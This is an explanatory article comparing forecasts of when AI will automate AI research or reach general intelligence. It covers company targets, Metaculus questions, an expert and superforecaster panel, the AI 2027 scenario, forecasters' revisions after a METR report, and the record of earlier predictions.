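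OpenAI has set a target, rather than made a forecast, of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. OpenAI itself judged that it had reached its previous goal, the research intern, and could also be the one to judge whether it has met this target. Chan and colleagues give a date for a narrower event, AI that can complete research projects lasting months, and call the extrapolations behind that date tentative.

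Anyone can submit a forecast on the site Metaculus. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes a conversation, exam questions and an old video game. Its question on the "first general AI system" also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics would push back the date even if AI had taken over AI research long before.

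The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The paper defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

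| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are preferable to the best people without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor with nobody involved | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
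| Chan and colleagues | AI completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

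The last two dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Together, the experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Definitions explain some of the spread. AI research is one occupation, done mostly on computers, so AI could automate it long before law or accounting. But the event in the table's second row is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, and the forecasters in that row give it about even odds of happening before 2028. The panel's forecast for nearly the same thing is two decades later. The panel answered before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

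Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive described this in a 2024 essay as, roughly, an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The company's descriptions leave important aspects unclear, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer parts of the definition. This ambiguity will make it hard to say whether the prediction came true.

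### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that METR's report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

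Greenblatt's low expectation was not unusual. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked about 1.6 times as fast with AI, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. In March, Anthropic's staff were reporting a speedup of about 4 times. Outsiders had good reasons to discount those self-reports, because the programmers in METR's first trial had been so wrong about AI's effect on their speed. But they may have discounted them too much.

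Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, reached a similar view. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects much faster gains in the next year or two. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down.

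Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly. He had already taken AI companies' accounts of their own progress seriously and was surprised that others had not. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, on his blog thezvi, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised if there weren't something close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

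In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam is unconvinced by the pace of progress that *AI 2027* and METR's trend predict. He cites OpenAI's figures for tasks inside the company. The length of task that its AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either would predict, and the gap is widening. He uses little data from Anthropic because that company has not published figures in the same detail.

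Naam's evidence is more relevant to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher than to METR's finding, which is mostly about AI helping people. A company won't prefer to have only AI researchers until AI can reliably do long, messy tasks without help, and OpenAI's figures show slow progress on those tasks. A large speed-up in 2026 therefore doesn't guarantee full automation in 2027.

### Forecasts that came due

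Forecasts of AI have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

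Kokotajlo's reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten, a blog written by a friend and collaborator of his, judged it broadly correct about the following years. Its errors included dating AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy to 2025 and US limits on chip exports to China to 2024, when both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen. One good forecast does not show how accurate the next one will be.

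*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. Its authors found that the measurable quantities it forecast for 2025 had progressed at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR was right. The two assessments use different measures, so AI may have been behind the forecast on benchmarks but become useful to researchers earlier than predicted.

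Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that his dates had slipped, and the model that the project released in December also gave later dates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, took Kokotajlo's statement as a vindication. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 or in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade. Within a year, Kokotajlo had changed his mind and the forecasts had moved earlier again. The period covered by Marcus's forecast has not yet ended.

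Forecasters who follow AI closely have also been too cautious recently. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks appeared to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the roughly 4 times its author had expected. The author had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but reversed that view in the spring.

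### Judgement and measurement

These errors suggest relying on measurement to judge how fast AI research is going now. Informed people who had thought about the question for years differed from METR's estimate by more than its stated uncertainty would suggest, and they changed their minds when they saw METR's result. Lifland, Greenblatt and Shlegeris revised their dates mainly because of that report, so treating their new dates as further confirmation of its finding would count much of the evidence twice.

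Forecasters can't get a date from measurement alone, though. They also have to judge whether the recent trend will continue and what AI must be able to do before it can replace researchers. Experts have useful knowledge about both, but the panel and the AI Futures team are two decades apart on a similar question. A forecast with explicit steps is easier to use than a bare probability, because a reader can change one assumption and see how far the date moves. For example, a reader of the stage method might accept the five- to 25-fold speed-up but think people would need eight years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. That reader can put the gap at almost ten months instead of five months.

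Some of the new dates are close enough to test soon. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, the AI Futures team will have been wrong about an event it considered likely. A missed date will be much weaker evidence against the forecast if companies do slow down, since nearly all forecasts with early dates are conditional on no slowdown.
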